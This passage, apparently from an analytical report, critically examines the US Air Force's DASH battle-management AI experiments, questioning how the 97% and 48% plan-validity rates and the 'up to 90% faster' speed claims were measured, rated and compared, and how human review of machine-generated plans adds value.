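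Raters can judge distinguishability only by comparing plans. A tool that can produce hundreds of plans may produce many near-copies, and raters who look at each plan separately will pass them all.

### Invalid plans and hallucinations

The Air Force hasn't published an example of an invalid plan from DASH 3. The best example comes from DASH 2. Maj. Gen. Claude told The War Zone about a plan that paired a weapon with a target but didn't account for the weapon's infrared sensor and the cloudy weather.

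An infrared weapon finds its target by heat, which the water droplets in a thick cloud absorb and scatter. The sensor may detect nothing until the weapon is below the cloud, when it may be too late to steer. The pairing looks fine in a table of weapons and targets and would probably work on a clear day, so a program that has the table but no weather data can't identify the problem.

Claude called mistakes like this "fine-tuned types of things", and said a person might need to add only a little to make such a plan viable. Changing the weapon might be enough. The scoring rule matters because a pass-or-fail score gives a plan with one wrong weapon the same result as a hopeless plan. Lt. Nguyen's "80% solutions" in DASH 3 could have passed or failed. The organisers added weather by announcement, so the raters also needed a rule for whether a plan failed if it ignored a closed airfield that the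 software might never have been given.

The War Zone put "hallucinations" in its headline. The word usually means something false or invented that an AI system presents as fact. A plan would contain a hallucination if it relied on a tanker that didn't exist in the scenario, or gave a missile a range that appeared nowhere in the briefing. Claude's cloud example doesn't fit that meaning, because the weapon and the target were both real and the software had left something out.

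Ohlund told Henley that his team "didn't observe hallucinations" during DASH 3. Henley's release describes hallucinations as "incorrect or irrelevant outputs", but that is too broad to fit Ohlund's claim. Even the best tool fell short of 100%, so the Air Force counted some of its plans as incorrect. Ohlund presumably meant that nobody had seen the software make things up.

This is quite believable, because the tools worked from a fixed set of documents, which Breaking Defense described as a well-attested way to prevent hallucinations in generative AI. Some of the tools may not have used a language model, and a conventional program that picks aircraft from a list can't output one that isn't on it.

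Still, the claim depends on how well the outputs were checked. Henley wrote that the organisers "diligently monitored the outputs throughout the experiment", but didn't say how. An invented tanker is easy to catch, since a simple program can compare every name in a plan with the list of available forces. A slightly wrong missile probability is much harder to find, especially if the tools were producing thousands of answers an hour, as some did in DASH 2, because nobody could have read them all. Collins later wrote that Ohlund had seen no hallucinations during "the experiments", but Ohlund was talking only about DASH 3.

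There is also no matching hallucination figure for people, although the crews often misremembered the briefing. A battle manager who confidently gives the wrong range for a missile has made much the same error as a chatbot that invents one, but the Air Force would record it, if at all, as an ordinary mistake. So "no hallucinations" doesn't show that the software made fewer false statements than the crews, though it may well have.

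Some errors leave no plan for a rater to mark, such as when a crew is too busy to notice a request or a tool fails to recognise a message. The organisers planned to count these missed decision opportunities, according to the request for proposals, but they haven't published the count for either side.

### Blind rating and agreement between raters

A rater who knows that a plan came from software may judge it differently. Someone who has promoted these tools for two years might forgive a small mistake, while a battle manager who doubts them, as Nguyen did at first, might look harder for errors. Researchers address this by blinding, or hiding each plan's source from the people who score it.

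Blinding the raters in DASH 3 would have taken some work, because the human and AI plans probably looked very different. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the crews were under pressure to "give me your plan, go go go", which suggests that they delivered at least some plans out loud or as rough notes. The software would have produced tidy routes and timings, so a rater could easily have told the two apart. Roughness could also have lowered the crews' scores. An experienced battle manager may not bother to say that the fighters will land at their home base afterwards, and a strict rater could then call the plan incomplete.

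*Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations*, which covers US Army research that also included the two teams at Fort Leavenworth, shows how to deal with this. The researchers took five scenarios from past exercises and the plans military staffs had made for them. They ran their planning software on the same scenarios and had a retired officer lightly edit the results. Then they put all the plans into the same spreadsheet format and gave them to nine judges, mostly serving colonels and lieutenant colonels, without revealing which plans came from the software. The software's plans got an average grade of 4.2 and the staffs' plans 4.4, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 2.0.

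The spread was ten times as large as the difference between the averages. Some of it must have come from real differences between plans, and some from judges who disagreed about the same plan. A study needs several judges per plan to separate the two. If each DASH 3 plan had only one rater, even the Air Force couldn't tell how much of the result depended on who rated which plan.

High agreement between raters can be misleading when nearly every plan passes, because they would agree on most plans by chance. If two raters each passed 97 out of 100 machine plans at random, they would both pass a given plan 94.09% of the time (0.97 × 0.97) and both fail it 0.09% of the time (0.03 × 0.03), so they would agree on about 94% of the plans. For human plans, with a pass rate of 48%, the same calculation gives about 50%.

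Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this. It takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most that was possible:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the two raters agreed on 80% of the human plans, kappa would be (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50, or 0.6, which most researchers would call reasonable. If they agreed on 96% of the machine plans, kappa would be (0.96 − 0.942) ÷ 0.058, or about 0.3, so the higher percentage would be weaker evidence that the raters shared a standard.

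Poor rating probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 97% and 48%. Random disagreement between raters would make both figures less precise, but it seems unlikely to produce a 49-point difference. A consistent bias could account for a good part of it, though. For example, if 20 of the 52 failures in every 100 crew plans occurred only because the crew had left an obvious step unstated, a more generous rater would have passed 68 plans instead of 48. The best tool would still be well ahead, but by 29 points instead of 49.

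The Air Force Research Laboratory's magazine describes SimMD, a platform that the company Aptima developed with the laboratory's support to evaluate training simulators and other software. SimMD combines ratings from operators, instructors and trainees and tests whether the raters agree. Its users have already applied it to AI tools for air battle management, but the article doesn't connect it with DASH.

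In another project described in the same magazine, Air Force Academy cadets ran a study in which people came up with ideas for military technology, such as a system for silent communication, with or without an AI assistant. Experts scored each idea separately for originality, effectiveness and ease of implementation. In the preliminary results, ideas developed with AI tended to be more original but harder to implement, a difference that a single pass-or-fail mark would have hidden.

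DASH 3 could have used the same approach by scoring "viable" and "tactically valid" separately. If the crews mostly failed on viability, through mistakes in fuel, timing and missile probabilities, a good calculator and a lookup sheet might have closed much of the gap. If their tactics were unsound, the Air Force would have a more serious problem and would have to look at how it trains them. The reports of crews losing track of the briefing make viability mistakes the more likely explanation, but only separate scores could confirm it.

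## What the 97% and 48% figures count

Both figures are validity rates, and a validity rate is a fraction:

validity rate = plans judged viable and tactically valid ÷ plans submitted

Henley gave the percentages for the best tool and for the crews, but not the counts behind them. The Air Force also hasn't published the number of problems, how much scores varied between crews, or the scores of the other six tools.

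If every plan either passed or failed, the percentages set a minimum for the number of plans. The best tool must have submitted at least 29, because one failure in 29 gives 96.6%, which rounds to 97%, while one failure in 28 gives 96.4%, which rounds to 96%. The crews could have reached 48% with as few as 21 plans, ten of them valid.

At 19 minutes a plan, a crew would finish three in an hour and need seven one-hour runs to produce 21. But the 19 minutes may have covered several plans, as the 16 minutes did in DASH 2, in which case the total could be two or three times larger. The crews probably produced dozens of plans rather than hundreds.

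The software's total could be far larger. Some DASH 2 tools produced thousands of solutions in an hour, and if the DASH 3 tools did anything similar, the raters must have scored only a selection. It matters a great deal which plans they selected. A tool might list 100 plans for a problem, with excellent ones at the top and clumsy ones at the bottom, and score 97% on its first three but 60% on the whole list. (People make a selection too, by dropping bad ideas before they say them aloud.)

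The 48% also depends on how the Air Force combined the crews' results. Suppose one crew submits two plans, both valid, and another submits ten, of which three are valid. Together they have five valid plans out of 12, or 42%. But the average of the two crews' rates, 100% and 30%, is 65%.

Problems that a crew never answers don't lower its validity rate. If a crew answers five of ten problems with one plan each, and three of those plans are valid, its validity rate is 60% but it has solved only 30% of the problems. Henley reported that in DASH 1 the software responded to more than twice as many dilemmas as people working alone. If the DASH 3 crews also left many problems unanswered, the 48% overstates how well they did.

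### The best tool against the average crew

Ohlund's phrase for the 97%, "best in machine-class solutions", is ambiguous, but he later told Breaking Defense about the work "that particular company" had done on its data. So the 97% is the score of one tool, which somebody chose after seeing the scores, while the 48% covers all the crews.

It would be fairer to compare the best tool with the best crew, or all the tools with all the crews. For example, if six crews had validity rates of 20%, 30%, 45%, 55%, 65% and 73%, they would average 48%, but the best crew would be only 24 points behind the best tool.

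The tools' average score can't be worked out from the published figures. If one tool scored 97% and the other six averaged 40%, the average for all seven would be 48%, the same as the crews'. The real average was probably higher, but nothing published rules out 48%. Breaking Defense's headline says that "AI tools" outperformed human planners, but the article credits only "at least one" of them with fewer errors.

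It is reasonable to quote the best AI tool's score and the average score for people, provided the tool would do as well on new problems. The Air Force can buy the best of the seven products, but it can't replace its whole force with its best crew. The winner of any contest has usually had some luck, though, so the best tool's score may overstate how well it would do again.

Luck can raise the winner's score. If all seven tools were equally good, with a true validity rate of 85%, and each submitted 30 plans, a tool would get 25.5 plans right on average. Chance would typically move its score up or down by about two plans. The best of the seven would get about 28 right, or 93%. In roughly 29% of such contests, the winner would get at least 29 right and could report a score of 97% or more. In a second contest, the same tool would score about 85% on average.

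The remedy is to run the winner again on problems it hasn't seen. The 2026 experiments gave the Air Force a chance to do this, but it has released no validity rates from them. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management*, Ohlund said early trends from the May event "strongly mirror our previous successes", but the trend he described was in speed.

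Luck of this kind is still far too weak to explain the whole gap. If all seven tools were as good as the crews, with a true rate of 48%, the best would typically score about 60% on 30 plans and practically never reach 97%.

### How much small samples matter

A percentage from a few dozen plans is a rough estimate of how a crew or tool would do in the long run. The usual way to show how rough is a 95% interval, a range from a method that captures the true rate in about 95 samples out of 100. The simplest formula fails for scores near 100%. For 32 valid plans out of 33, it gives a range that runs up to 103%. The Wilson interval avoids this:

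(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of plans, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The counts below are assumptions, chosen to match the published percentages.

| | Assumed count | Validity rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crews | 12 of 25 | 48% | about 30% to 67% |
| Best tool | 32 of 33 | 97% | about 85% to 99% |

With these counts, the crews might be right anywhere from a third to two thirds of the time, a big difference for anyone deciding how much help they need. But that range doesn't overlap with the tool's. If the crews and the tool had the same true rate, a split at least this lopsided would turn up in about one in 58,000 trials (by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts). Because there were seven tools to choose from, such a fluke could be up to seven times more likely, or about one in 8,000.

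That calculation overstates the evidence because it treats every plan as independent, when plans for the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. A crew that misreads a missile's range may use the wrong number in all three of its plans, and a program with a faulty rule will apply it every time it comes up.

The number of failures is a poor measure of how many different things went wrong. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that a single fix to one company's algorithm in DASH 2 would have raised its valid recommendations from about 70% to more than 90%. One flaw therefore caused at least 20 of every 30 failures.

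Statisticians allow for this by working out an effective number of plans:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

In this formula, m is the number of plans per problem, and r measures how strongly plans for the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If the 25 human plans came from five problems with five plans each, and r was 0.5, the formula would divide their number by three, leaving the equivalent of about eight independent plans. The crews' interval would widen to about 21% to 77%. Dividing the tool's 33 plans by three as well gives an interval of about 70% to nearly 100%. The two intervals overlap slightly, but a 49-point gap would still be unlikely to come from luck alone.

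The same correction applies to very large counts. If a tool produces 6,000 solutions to 20 problems, and its solutions to each problem mostly pass or fail together, it has effectively about 20 observations. At a 70% validity rate, the margin of error is then about 20 percentage points, compared with about one point if all 6,000 solutions were independent. SIGNAL Media reported that the organisers also rotated the operators, so one strong planner could have contributed to several crews' scores.

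So the best tool very probably beat the crews on these problems under these conditions. Selection and small samples alone would not easily produce a gap this wide, though they could easily make it 10 or 20 points too wide or too narrow. Bias would be a separate problem. If the data preparation or the raters favoured the software, a trial with ten times as many plans would have given a more precise result with the same bias.

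### What a score for each plan leaves out

A commander carries out one plan, so having at least one good option matters more than how many options are bad. If a crew offers three plans, each with a 48% chance of being valid, and their faults are independent, all three are invalid 14% of the time (0.52 × 0.52 × 0.52). The commander has at least one valid plan the other 86% of the time.

That 86% is a best case. If any misreading of the briefing carries into all three plans, they are either all valid or all invalid, and the figure drops back to 48%. A real crew's figure is probably somewhere in between. Somebody also has to recognise the valid plan, which is hard if the crew believed in all three.

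A high validity rate can also hide poor results on a particular problem. Suppose a tool gets two problems. For the first, it produces 95 versions of one valid plan, with slightly different take-off times. For the second, it produces five plans, three of them invalid. Its overall validity rate is 97%, even though most of its plans for the second problem are invalid. Scoring each problem separately and counting near-copies once would give a more useful result.

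Validity also doesn't measure which of two valid plans is better. In the example of the drifting ship, one plan might guard the ship with 16 fighters and another with six fighters and two tankers. Both could pass, but a commander short of fighters would much prefer the second, and one short of tankers might prefer the first. A tool that always found the least wasteful safe plan would get the same score as one that always found the most wasteful.

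The organisers did want to know how good the plans were and what losses they would involve. After DASH 2, the Department of War quoted Ohlund as looking forward to an experiment in which machines would help "illuminate risk, opportunity gain/loss, material gain/loss". He meant DASH 3, but no such measures have appeared.

A pass-or-fail count also ignores whether a tool marks the plans it is unsure about. In its request for DASH 2, the U.S. Air Force asked for software that would "expose uncertainties, gaps, and conflicts" in its matches. If two tools are both right 97% of the time but only one marks its doubtful plans, that tool is much safer to use, even though both have the same validity rate.

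### Why the earlier sprints found no such gap

In early September 2025, shortly before DASH 3 began, the Air Force was still reporting that software made about as many mistakes as people did.

| Sprint | Decision tested | Software | Crews |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Which actions are possible, permissible and desirable | Errors on a par with people's | No rate published |
| DASH 2, July–August 2025 | Which asset should act | Errors on a par with people's; one company at about 70% valid | No rate published |
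| DASH 3, September 2025 | How to build the full plan | Best tool 97% valid | 48% valid |

The software's advantage in the first two sprints was in quantity. Col. Cannon's claim that it produced three times as many valid solutions in DASH 1 could be true even if the software and the human crews had the same error rate. If a crew offers ten solutions and seven are valid, software with the same error rate that offers 30 has 21 valid ones. DASH 3 was the first sprint for which the Air Force claimed a large advantage in quality.

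Part of the change is in the reporting. Cannon's "machine answer errors" in DASH 1 and Ohlund's "software error rates" in DASH 2 seem to describe the tools in general, but for DASH 3 the Air Force published only the best score. The best tool in DASH 2 may also have been well ahead of the crews, and the average tool in DASH 3 may have been close to them.

That can't account for the 48%, which covers all the crews. DASH 2 has no published human score, but Ohlund's remark about similar error rates allows a guess. If about 70% of the crews' plans in DASH 2 were valid, as with the one company that has a published score, then the 49-point gap in DASH 3 consists of a 22-point fall for people and a 27-point rise for software. If 90% were valid, people fell by 42 points and software rose by only seven. The tasks were different, so these changes don't measure whether anyone got better or worse. Still,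 the crews' low score seems to need at least as much explanation as the software's high one.

The most convincing explanation for the low score is that a full plan has more places to go wrong than the choice of an asset alone. It also needs a tanker, a jammer, a route, timings and other parts. If a plan has seven parts and a crew gets each one right 90% of the time, the chance that all seven are right is 0.9 to the seventh power, or 48%. Real plans don't divide so neatly, and the match with the published figure is partly luck, but the example shows how competent people can produce mostly invalid plans. To reach 97% on the same seven parts, software has to get each one right about 99.6% of the time, which is realistic for fuel and timing because a program can check them automatically.

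Unfamiliar problems probably explain more of the 48% figure than of the change between sprints. The DASH 2 crews were also working outside their training, and they were still about as accurate as the software.

The September 2024 sprint, which tested the same function as DASH 3, is weak evidence that the task made the difference. Cannon told the U.S. Air Force that early analysis of that week's results suggested they "certainly exceeded human ability". Software therefore seems to have outperformed people both times the Air Force tested full plans, and to have matched them both times it tested a smaller decision. But Cannon was discussing completeness, which favours a machine that can go through every option, and he added that the data weren't yet good enough for final assertions.

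Better tools could explain some of the rise in the software's score. Maj. Gen. Claude told Breaking Defense that avoiding errors like those in DASH 2 meant making sure "all the right factors are included". The War Zone reported that many of the same companies returned for DASH 3, and they presumably brought their corrections. A company that had needed one fix to get above 90% had several weeks to make it. But DASH 3 was another two-week sprint on a different function, so much of the code must have been new.

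Clean data has the most direct support as an explanation, since Ohlund connected the 97% with that company's work on the briefing package. Careful preparation would remove many of the data problems that companies had in DASH 2. It would also help explain why one tool stood out, if the makers of the other six had prepared less thoroughly.

The software may also have had cleaner inputs than it would in real use. According to the U.S. Air Force request for DASH 3, the function starts from assets already matched to their effects. If the organisers supplied correct matches, the tools could not have made the typical DASH 2 mistake of choosing the wrong weapon. In real use, another program would supply the matches. If that program were right 90% of the time and the planner 97% of the time, only about 87% of the finished plans would be valid. Crews working from the same matches would have had the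 same help, so correct matches could explain the tool's high score but not its lead over the crews.

It is harder to tell whether the standard changed, because the Air Force hasn't published it for any of the sprints. The requests for DASH 2 and DASH 3 list the same criteria, and Ohlund used almost the same words about both, "viability and validity" for DASH 2 and "viability and tactical validity" for DASH 3. A stricter or more lenient standard would have moved everybody's score in the same direction, so a change in strictness alone can't easily explain why the scores for people and software moved in opposite directions. A change in what the raters looked for could explain it. For example, giving more weight to completeness and exact timings in DASH 3 would have raised the software's score and lowered the crews'.

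On this evidence, the crews most likely scored only 48% because the task was long. One tool most likely reached 97% because of data preparation, and partly because it was picked as the best of seven. The other six tools' scores would be a good test. If most of them were also above 80%, software in general is probably better than hurried crews at assembling long plans. If they were scattered around 50%, the 97% reflects one company's two weeks of work more than the ability of software in general.

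## What "up to 90% faster" measures

The published speed figures for DASH 3 are inconsistent. Henley said people took around 19 minutes, while the software took "under one minute" and was "up to 90% faster". If "90% faster" means taking 90% less time, the software took about 2 minutes. If it means working at 1.9 times the speed, the software took about 10 minutes.

If "90% faster" means 90% less time, the software took a tenth of 19 minutes, or 1 minute 54 seconds. If it means a 90% higher rate of work, as a car doing 95 mph is 90% faster than one doing 50, the software took 19 ÷ 1.9 = 10 minutes. A time of "under one minute" would be a saving of about 95% or more.

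| Software's time | Saving on 19 minutes | Times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 47% | 1.9 |
| 1 minute 54 seconds | 90% | 10 |
| 1 minute | 95% | 19 |
| 30 seconds | 97% | 38 |

The table includes 30 seconds because Henley also wrote of viable options being produced in "just tens of seconds". A 30-second plan would take 97% less time. This matches the 97% validity rate only by coincidence, and the Air Force has published no 97% figure for speed.

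"Up to" makes the mismatch worse. It should mark the largest saving anyone saw, but a one-minute plan already saves more than 90% of the typical human time. Ohlund may have been rounding down. The three statements can also all be true if the software's fastest plans were for problems that people solved quickly too. Suppose people took 8 minutes on an easy problem and 30 on a hard one, for an average of 19, while the software took 50 seconds and 4 minutes. The savings are then about 90% and 87%, even though one of the software's plans took less than a minute.

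"Up to" also means that 90% is the best case. A tool that saved 90% of the time on one problem and 20% on each of nine others would be "up to 90% faster", with an average saving of 27%. Elizabeth Frost left out "up to" in her interview with the Dayton Daily News, which makes the 90% sound like an average.

No source gives a separate speed for the tool with the 97% validity rate, so it may not have been the fastest.

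### What the clock covered

Timing a plan requires rules for when the clock starts, when it stops and how much work counts as one result. The Air Force hasn't published these rules for DASH 3, though some are clear from the sources.

Neither side's time included reading the briefing. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that people and software received the documents "to read before the experiment". If a crew looked up a missile's range again during the run, that time presumably counted toward its 19 minutes.

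The measured time almost certainly also left out preparing the data for the software, since the developers did that beforehand. Leaving it out is reasonable if the same data will be used for thousands of plans, but less so if the situation is new. If the preparation took one developer eight hours, and each plan then saved a crew 18 minutes, the software would have to produce 27 plans to save any time overall.

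No source says whether the software's time included a person checking the plan. It probably didn't, because Ohlund described how long the software took to "generate" courses of action, and a minute is very little time to check a plan with tankers, jammers and routes. But the crews' 19 minutes must have included some checking, because people usually notice problems with a plan while making it.

The biggest open question is whether each time covers one plan or several. Henley used the plural for both the crews and the software. If a crew produced three plans in its 19 minutes and the software needed a minute per plan, the software was only about six times as fast. If a crew produced one plan and the software produced ten in its minute, the software was 190 times as fast per plan.

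Crew size also matters. The U.S. Air Force wrote in 2024 that generating courses of action involved "numerous personnel". If four people spend 19 minutes on a plan, it takes 76 person-minutes of work. A tool that let one person do the job in the same 19 minutes would save 57 person-minutes without producing the plan any faster.

### The conflicting speeds in DASH 2

Officials were just as imprecise about DASH 2. There are at least four accounts of how long it took to match assets to a target.

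| Who gave the figure | Software | Crews | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohlund | Not given | Not given | 16-fold |
| Henley | Under 10 seconds | Not given | Not given |
| Maj. Gen. Claude | About 8 seconds for ten options | About 16 minutes for three options | 120-fold (calculated) |
| Senior Airman Besner Carranza | "Much faster", as DefenseScoop put it | About 10 minutes | Not given |

Ohlund gave the sixteen-fold figure to DefenseScoop in early September 2025. Later that month, Henley gave the software's time but no multiple in the official release, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. Claude, speaking from memory, told The War Zone, "I think it was roughly eight seconds", so the 120-fold ratio is approximate. Breaking Defense calculated a 400-fold difference from the same numbers by dividing each time by the number of options.

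The sixteen-fold figure doesn't match the others. If the software took under ten seconds and was sixteen times as fast as people, the people took less than 2 minutes 40 seconds. But Carranza, a battle manager in the trial, remembered the entire process taking about 10 minutes during the baseline run, and Claude said 16 minutes.

Different start and stop points could produce all of these numbers from one event. In the following timeline, the 8 seconds, 10 minutes and 16 minutes come from the accounts above, and the rest is invented:

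- **Without the software:** A request arrives while the crew is busy. The crew starts on it six minutes later and finishes ten minutes after that, 16 minutes after the request came in.
- **With the software:** A ranked list appears 8 seconds after the request. The battle manager reads it and makes a choice one minute after the request came in.

The crew took 16 minutes from the arrival of the request, as Claude said, or 10 minutes from when it started work, as Carranza said. The software produced its list in 8 seconds, which fits both Claude's and Henley's accounts, and 16 minutes is 120 times as long. But if timing ends when a person has made a choice, the comparison is 16 minutes against one minute, which is the sixteen-fold difference Ohlund gave.

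Some evidence supports this explanation. Henley wrote that the organisers measured speed in the final demonstrations, which included people using the software, so they should have had times for the whole human-machine team. But Ohlund said that "the machines made recommendations sixteen-fold faster", which sounds like it refers to the software alone.

The same idea would fit DASH 3. If a plan took just under a minute to generate and someone took about a minute to read and accept it, the total would be roughly 1 minute 54 seconds, or 90% less than 19 minutes. But a minute seems too short to read and accept a full plan, especially one that Lt. Nguyen would have called an "80% solution" and still had to finish.

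The figures for quantity in DASH 2 are also hard to reconcile. Ohlund reported a thirty-fold increase in solutions, but Claude's figures of ten options against three give only about a three-fold increase per request. Three options every 16 minutes is about 11 an hour, which would make the two tools that each produced more than 6,000 in an hour over 500 times as productive. Ohlund may have been averaging over all the tools, or several people in a crew may have been producing options at once.

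### Completed taskings per crew

Software's planning speed matters most when a target is about to disappear. If a missile launcher will drive away in ten minutes, a plan that takes 19 minutes to generate comes too late. A crew planning to protect a drifting ship for 12 hours can spare the 19 minutes, unless other requests are waiting.

A tasking is a request to find forces for a job and plan how to use them. In a busy battle, other taskings are usually waiting, so a better measure is how many a crew completes in an hour. It includes the time people spend reading, choosing and correcting, however fast the software is.

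The best public evidence comes from the May 2026 follow-up, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH), which chained together tools for all three functions. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint to ensure mission*, Henley quoted Capt. Adam Sochia, the battle manager whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could do "five or six" with the tool.

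That works out to between 8 minutes 20 seconds and 12 minutes per tasking, a saving of 80% to 83%. Sochia then put it slightly differently. He said that in the time for one tasking, the tool gave his team what it needed for "five or more additional taskings", which would make at least six in all.

His starting time of 50 to 60 minutes is plausible for a crew doing all three steps by hand. People took about 19 minutes to build plans in DASH 3 and 10 to 16 minutes to match assets in DASH 2. Subtracting both from his starting time leaves 15 to 31 minutes for the first step, working out what actions are possible. This is only a rough check because the crews and problems were different.

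A five- or six-fold gain is large, but it is far smaller than the gain in generation speed, which was at least 19-fold in DASH 3 if the 19 minutes and the one minute cover the same amount of work. Some gap is unavoidable, because speeding up one part of a job leaves the other parts as slow as before. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

Here f is the share of the original time spent on work that the software takes over, and s is how many times faster the software does that work.

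Suppose a tasking takes 55 minutes by hand. The software takes over 47.5 minutes of the work and does it in 2.5 minutes, 19 times as fast. The crew still spends the other 7.5 minutes reading the options, choosing one and passing it on. The tasking now takes 10 minutes, so the crew is 5.5 times as fast, about what Sochia described. If the software were instantaneous, the tasking would still take 7.5 minutes, and the crew would be about 7.3 times as fast as by hand.

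Once a tool produces plans in under a minute, making it faster saves the crew little time. In this example, halving the human part of the job would save 3.75 minutes, more than the software's entire running time. A clearer display might therefore help more than a faster algorithm.

The seven-fold gain in DASH 1 was about the same size. Col. Cannon described it to Henley as an average for the "human-machine team". Because it includes the people, it is more informative than "up to 90% faster". The two sprints tested different work, but five- to seven-fold is a better guess at what a crew would gain than any of the generation speeds.

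The figure may still be too high for ordinary use. Sochia was one officer describing one team, which had had a week to practise. The developers sat directly behind the operators and kept changing the tools. Frost, who led MASH for the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Henley that their work produced "a remarkable increase in the volume and quality" of the plans submitted in the second week. A unit that received a finished tool without its developers might not do as well. A crew can also finish more taskings by checking them less. Sochia called the tool's options accurate, but the Air Force did not say what share of the completed taskings were valid.

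Final data from MASH would help with most of this. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reported on the experiment on 7 July, when the Air Force was still analysing the data, and no final figures had appeared by early December. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the organisers of the next sprint had collected data on the operators' workload, but gave no times. The laboratory's real-time scoring program was running at that sprint, so the Air Force may already have a count of the taskings each crew completed.

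## What human review of the machine's plans adds

The Air Force wants the tools to advise people, who then decide. "We always will have the human as the final decision-maker," Lt. Col. Finney told SIGNAL Media, and Ohlund told Henley much the same. The most important result would therefore be the quality of the plans people chose after reviewing the software's suggestions. The Air Force hasn't published that result for DASH 3. The 97% figure is probably for plans nobody had reviewed, and the 48% figure is for crews working without the tools.

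Human review could make the software's plans better or worse. A battle manager might notice that a plan sends fighters to a tanker that can't refuel them, and fix it in seconds. But they might also miss the mistake because the rest of the plan looks right, or reject a good plan because it looks odd.

### In the loop and on the loop

Ohlund told SIGNAL Media about two ways to divide the work between people and computers. With a "human in the loop", a person helps work out the options and chooses among them. With a "human on the loop", the computer makes all the recommendations and sorts, prioritises and sequences them, and the person will "just make some final decisions".

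In the example of the drifting ship, a battle manager in the loop might pick the fighters, ask the software to find a tanker, and then move the tanker's orbit farther from the coast. A battle manager on the loop would choose one plan from a ranked list of finished plans.

Ohlund uses "on the loop" to describe an arrangement in which somebody still has to approve the plan. In debates about autonomous weapons, the term usually describes a machine that acts by itself unless a supervisor stops it.

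Someone who receives a finished plan has to look for weak points that they would already know if they had helped to build it. But helping takes time, so a crew that takes part in the planning loses some of the software's speed.

Ohlund told Breaking Defense that planning staffs could not yet use any of the six companies' tools in real operations, and that none could replace human planners by itself. He didn't list what was missing, but the tools were prototypes built in a short sprint and tested on substitute data, and the Air Force still had to integrate weather.

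Generating courses of action is only one of the 13 battle management steps, and mistakes can build up from one step to the next. If software did all 13 steps, got each one right 97% of the time and made its mistakes independently, only 67% of the results would be free of errors. A reviewer who caught half the mistakes at every step would raise that to 82%. Real mistakes are not independent, and nobody knows whether software could reach 97% on the other steps. Still, the example is a reason to have people check the work between steps rather than only the final list.

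### The "80% solutions"

Lt. Nguyen, a sceptic, came to call some of the tools' outputs "about 80% solutions". Nguyen told Henley that the AI "didn't replace us" and that it gave crews a solid starting point.

Nguyen used 80% to describe how finished a plan was, while the 97% validity rate is the share of plans that passed, so the two figures don't conflict. A plan that uses 16 fighters to guard the drifting ship might pass, but a battle manager who knows two tankers are free would rewrite it to use six fighters.

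She may also have been talking about other tools. Only one of the seven scored 97%, and the organisers rotated the operators, so much of what she saw probably came from the other six. This explanation needs the fewest assumptions, though both explanations could be true.

Nguyen said the 80% solutions increased her trust in the system. That makes sense if she had learned which parts of a plan the software got right and which she had to fix. But greater trust is only useful if the software is reliable, and Henley's release quotes a few satisfied participants without any survey of the rest.

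Operators in DASH 2 gave a more specific reason for their confidence. Senior Airman Carranza told DefenseScoop that the software often explained its rankings. An explanation can help a reviewer find a mistake. For example, if the software recommends a weapon for its infrared sensor, a reviewer who knows the target is under cloud can object. But an explanation can also make a bad choice sound sensible.

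### Three hundred plans for one problem

DASH 2 suggests how much reviewing there could be. The two most productive tools each offered about 300 solutions per problem. At 30 seconds per solution, a person would need 150 minutes to read one tool's solutions to one problem and 50 hours to read all 6,000. A DASH 3 crew typically produced its own courses of action in 19 minutes, which is enough time to read only 38 of the software's. Thirty seconds is a low estimate for these, because a full plan takes longer to check than a choice of asset.

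The validity rate determines how many bad plans the reviewer has to find. In a list of 300 plans, nine are invalid at a rate of 97%, and 90 are invalid at 70%, roughly the rate one company's tool achieved in DASH 2. If the bad plans are scattered evenly, the reviewer sees one about every 17 minutes on the 97% list and every 100 seconds on the 70% list. Staying alert is much harder on the 97% list because bad plans appear so rarely.

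Battle managers wouldn't read the whole list if the software put the best plans first. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the DASH 2 tools could rank their recommendations by the commander's intent and the changing situation. A battle manager who reads only the top three plans needs 90 seconds for each problem, or half an hour for all 20. If mistakes are independent and unrelated to rank, a tool whose plans are valid 70% of the time has at least one valid plan in its top three about 97% of the time.

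A plan's mistakes may help it rank highly. A program ranks plans by what it can measure, so a plan that leaves out a major drawback can look better than it is. For the drifting ship, putting the tanker close to the coast reduces the number of fighters needed. A program designed to use fewer aircraft, but with no data on the coastal missiles, would rank that plan near the top.

In the worst case, the nine invalid plans on a list that is 97% valid are all ranked at the top, and a battle manager who reads only the top three sees no valid plan. Ranking saves nearly all the reading, but the crew has to trust the ranking instead of checking every plan. The Air Force hasn't published a validity rate for the top-ranked plans in either sprint.

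A crew could test the ranking without reading every plan. It could have the software prioritize saving tankers instead of fighters and see which plans stay near the top, or read a few plans from the middle of the list. A separate program could remove plans that break simple rules on fuel and timing, leaving people to judge the tactics.

### Whether people catch the mistakes

Automation bias is the habit of following a machine too readily, and algorithm aversion is the habit of rejecting it too readily. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested for both in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy.

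Each cadet had to identify ten aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of the wings and tail, with a time limit of seven or ten seconds. After a first answer, the cadet usually received advice from what the survey described as an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. The cadets took the survey in May 2025. The researchers compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries who had done the same tasks in 2022.

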